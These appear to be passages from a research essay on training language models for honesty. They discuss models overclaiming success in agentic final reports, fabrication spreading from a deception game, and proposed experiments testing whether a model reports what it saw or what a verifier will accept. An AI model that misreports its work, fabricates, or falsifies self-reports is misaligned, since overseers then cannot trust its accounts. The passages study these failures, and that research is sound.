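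This seems to conflict with *Spilling the Beans*, in which training on short questions and answers changed what a model admitted after long agentic jobs. The results may differ because the studies tested different things. Li, Phuong and Tan stopped the job and asked the model a direct question, which looks much the same after any task. Their training left the model's conduct during the job unchanged, just as safety training on chat left misconduct in agentic tasks. An agent's final report falls somewhere between an answer to a direct question and conduct during the job, since the agent writes it unprompted and as part of the job. Smyth and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 still commonly overclaimed in such reports after OpenAI had begun rewarding models for admitting that they couldn't complete impossible tasks.

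### From a game to ordinary dialogue

Dishonest habits can spread from one artificial setting to others, as fabrication did in the prosecutors that Wei and colleagues trained. Honest habits may spread less easily, because fabrication helps a persuasive agent in almost any conversation, whereas a crewmate is rewarded for grounded statements only while a log is running.

Honest habits learned in the game are even less likely to carry over to other settings if one model plays both crewmates and imposters and learns to be honest only as a crewmate. An assistant answering a customer's questions resembles neither role, so it is hard to predict from the game how the model will behave as an assistant.

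An experimenter could train three versions of one model: one to win, one to win while making claims that agree with the log, and one to win while making claims that agree with its own private survey answers. The experimenter could then give all three the tests that Wang and colleagues used. If the results from *Spilling the Beans* extend to reinforcement learning in games, the third version should be the most honest outside the game, unless it has learned to falsify its survey answers.

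The experimenter could also check which rule the second version has learned by corrupting the log and telling the agent. Suppose a crewmate watches Red enter Storage, and the environment then announces that a faulty sensor has logged the room as empty. When asked who was in Storage, the crewmate will say that Red was there if it has learned to report what it saw, and that the room was empty if it has learned to say what the verifier will accept.
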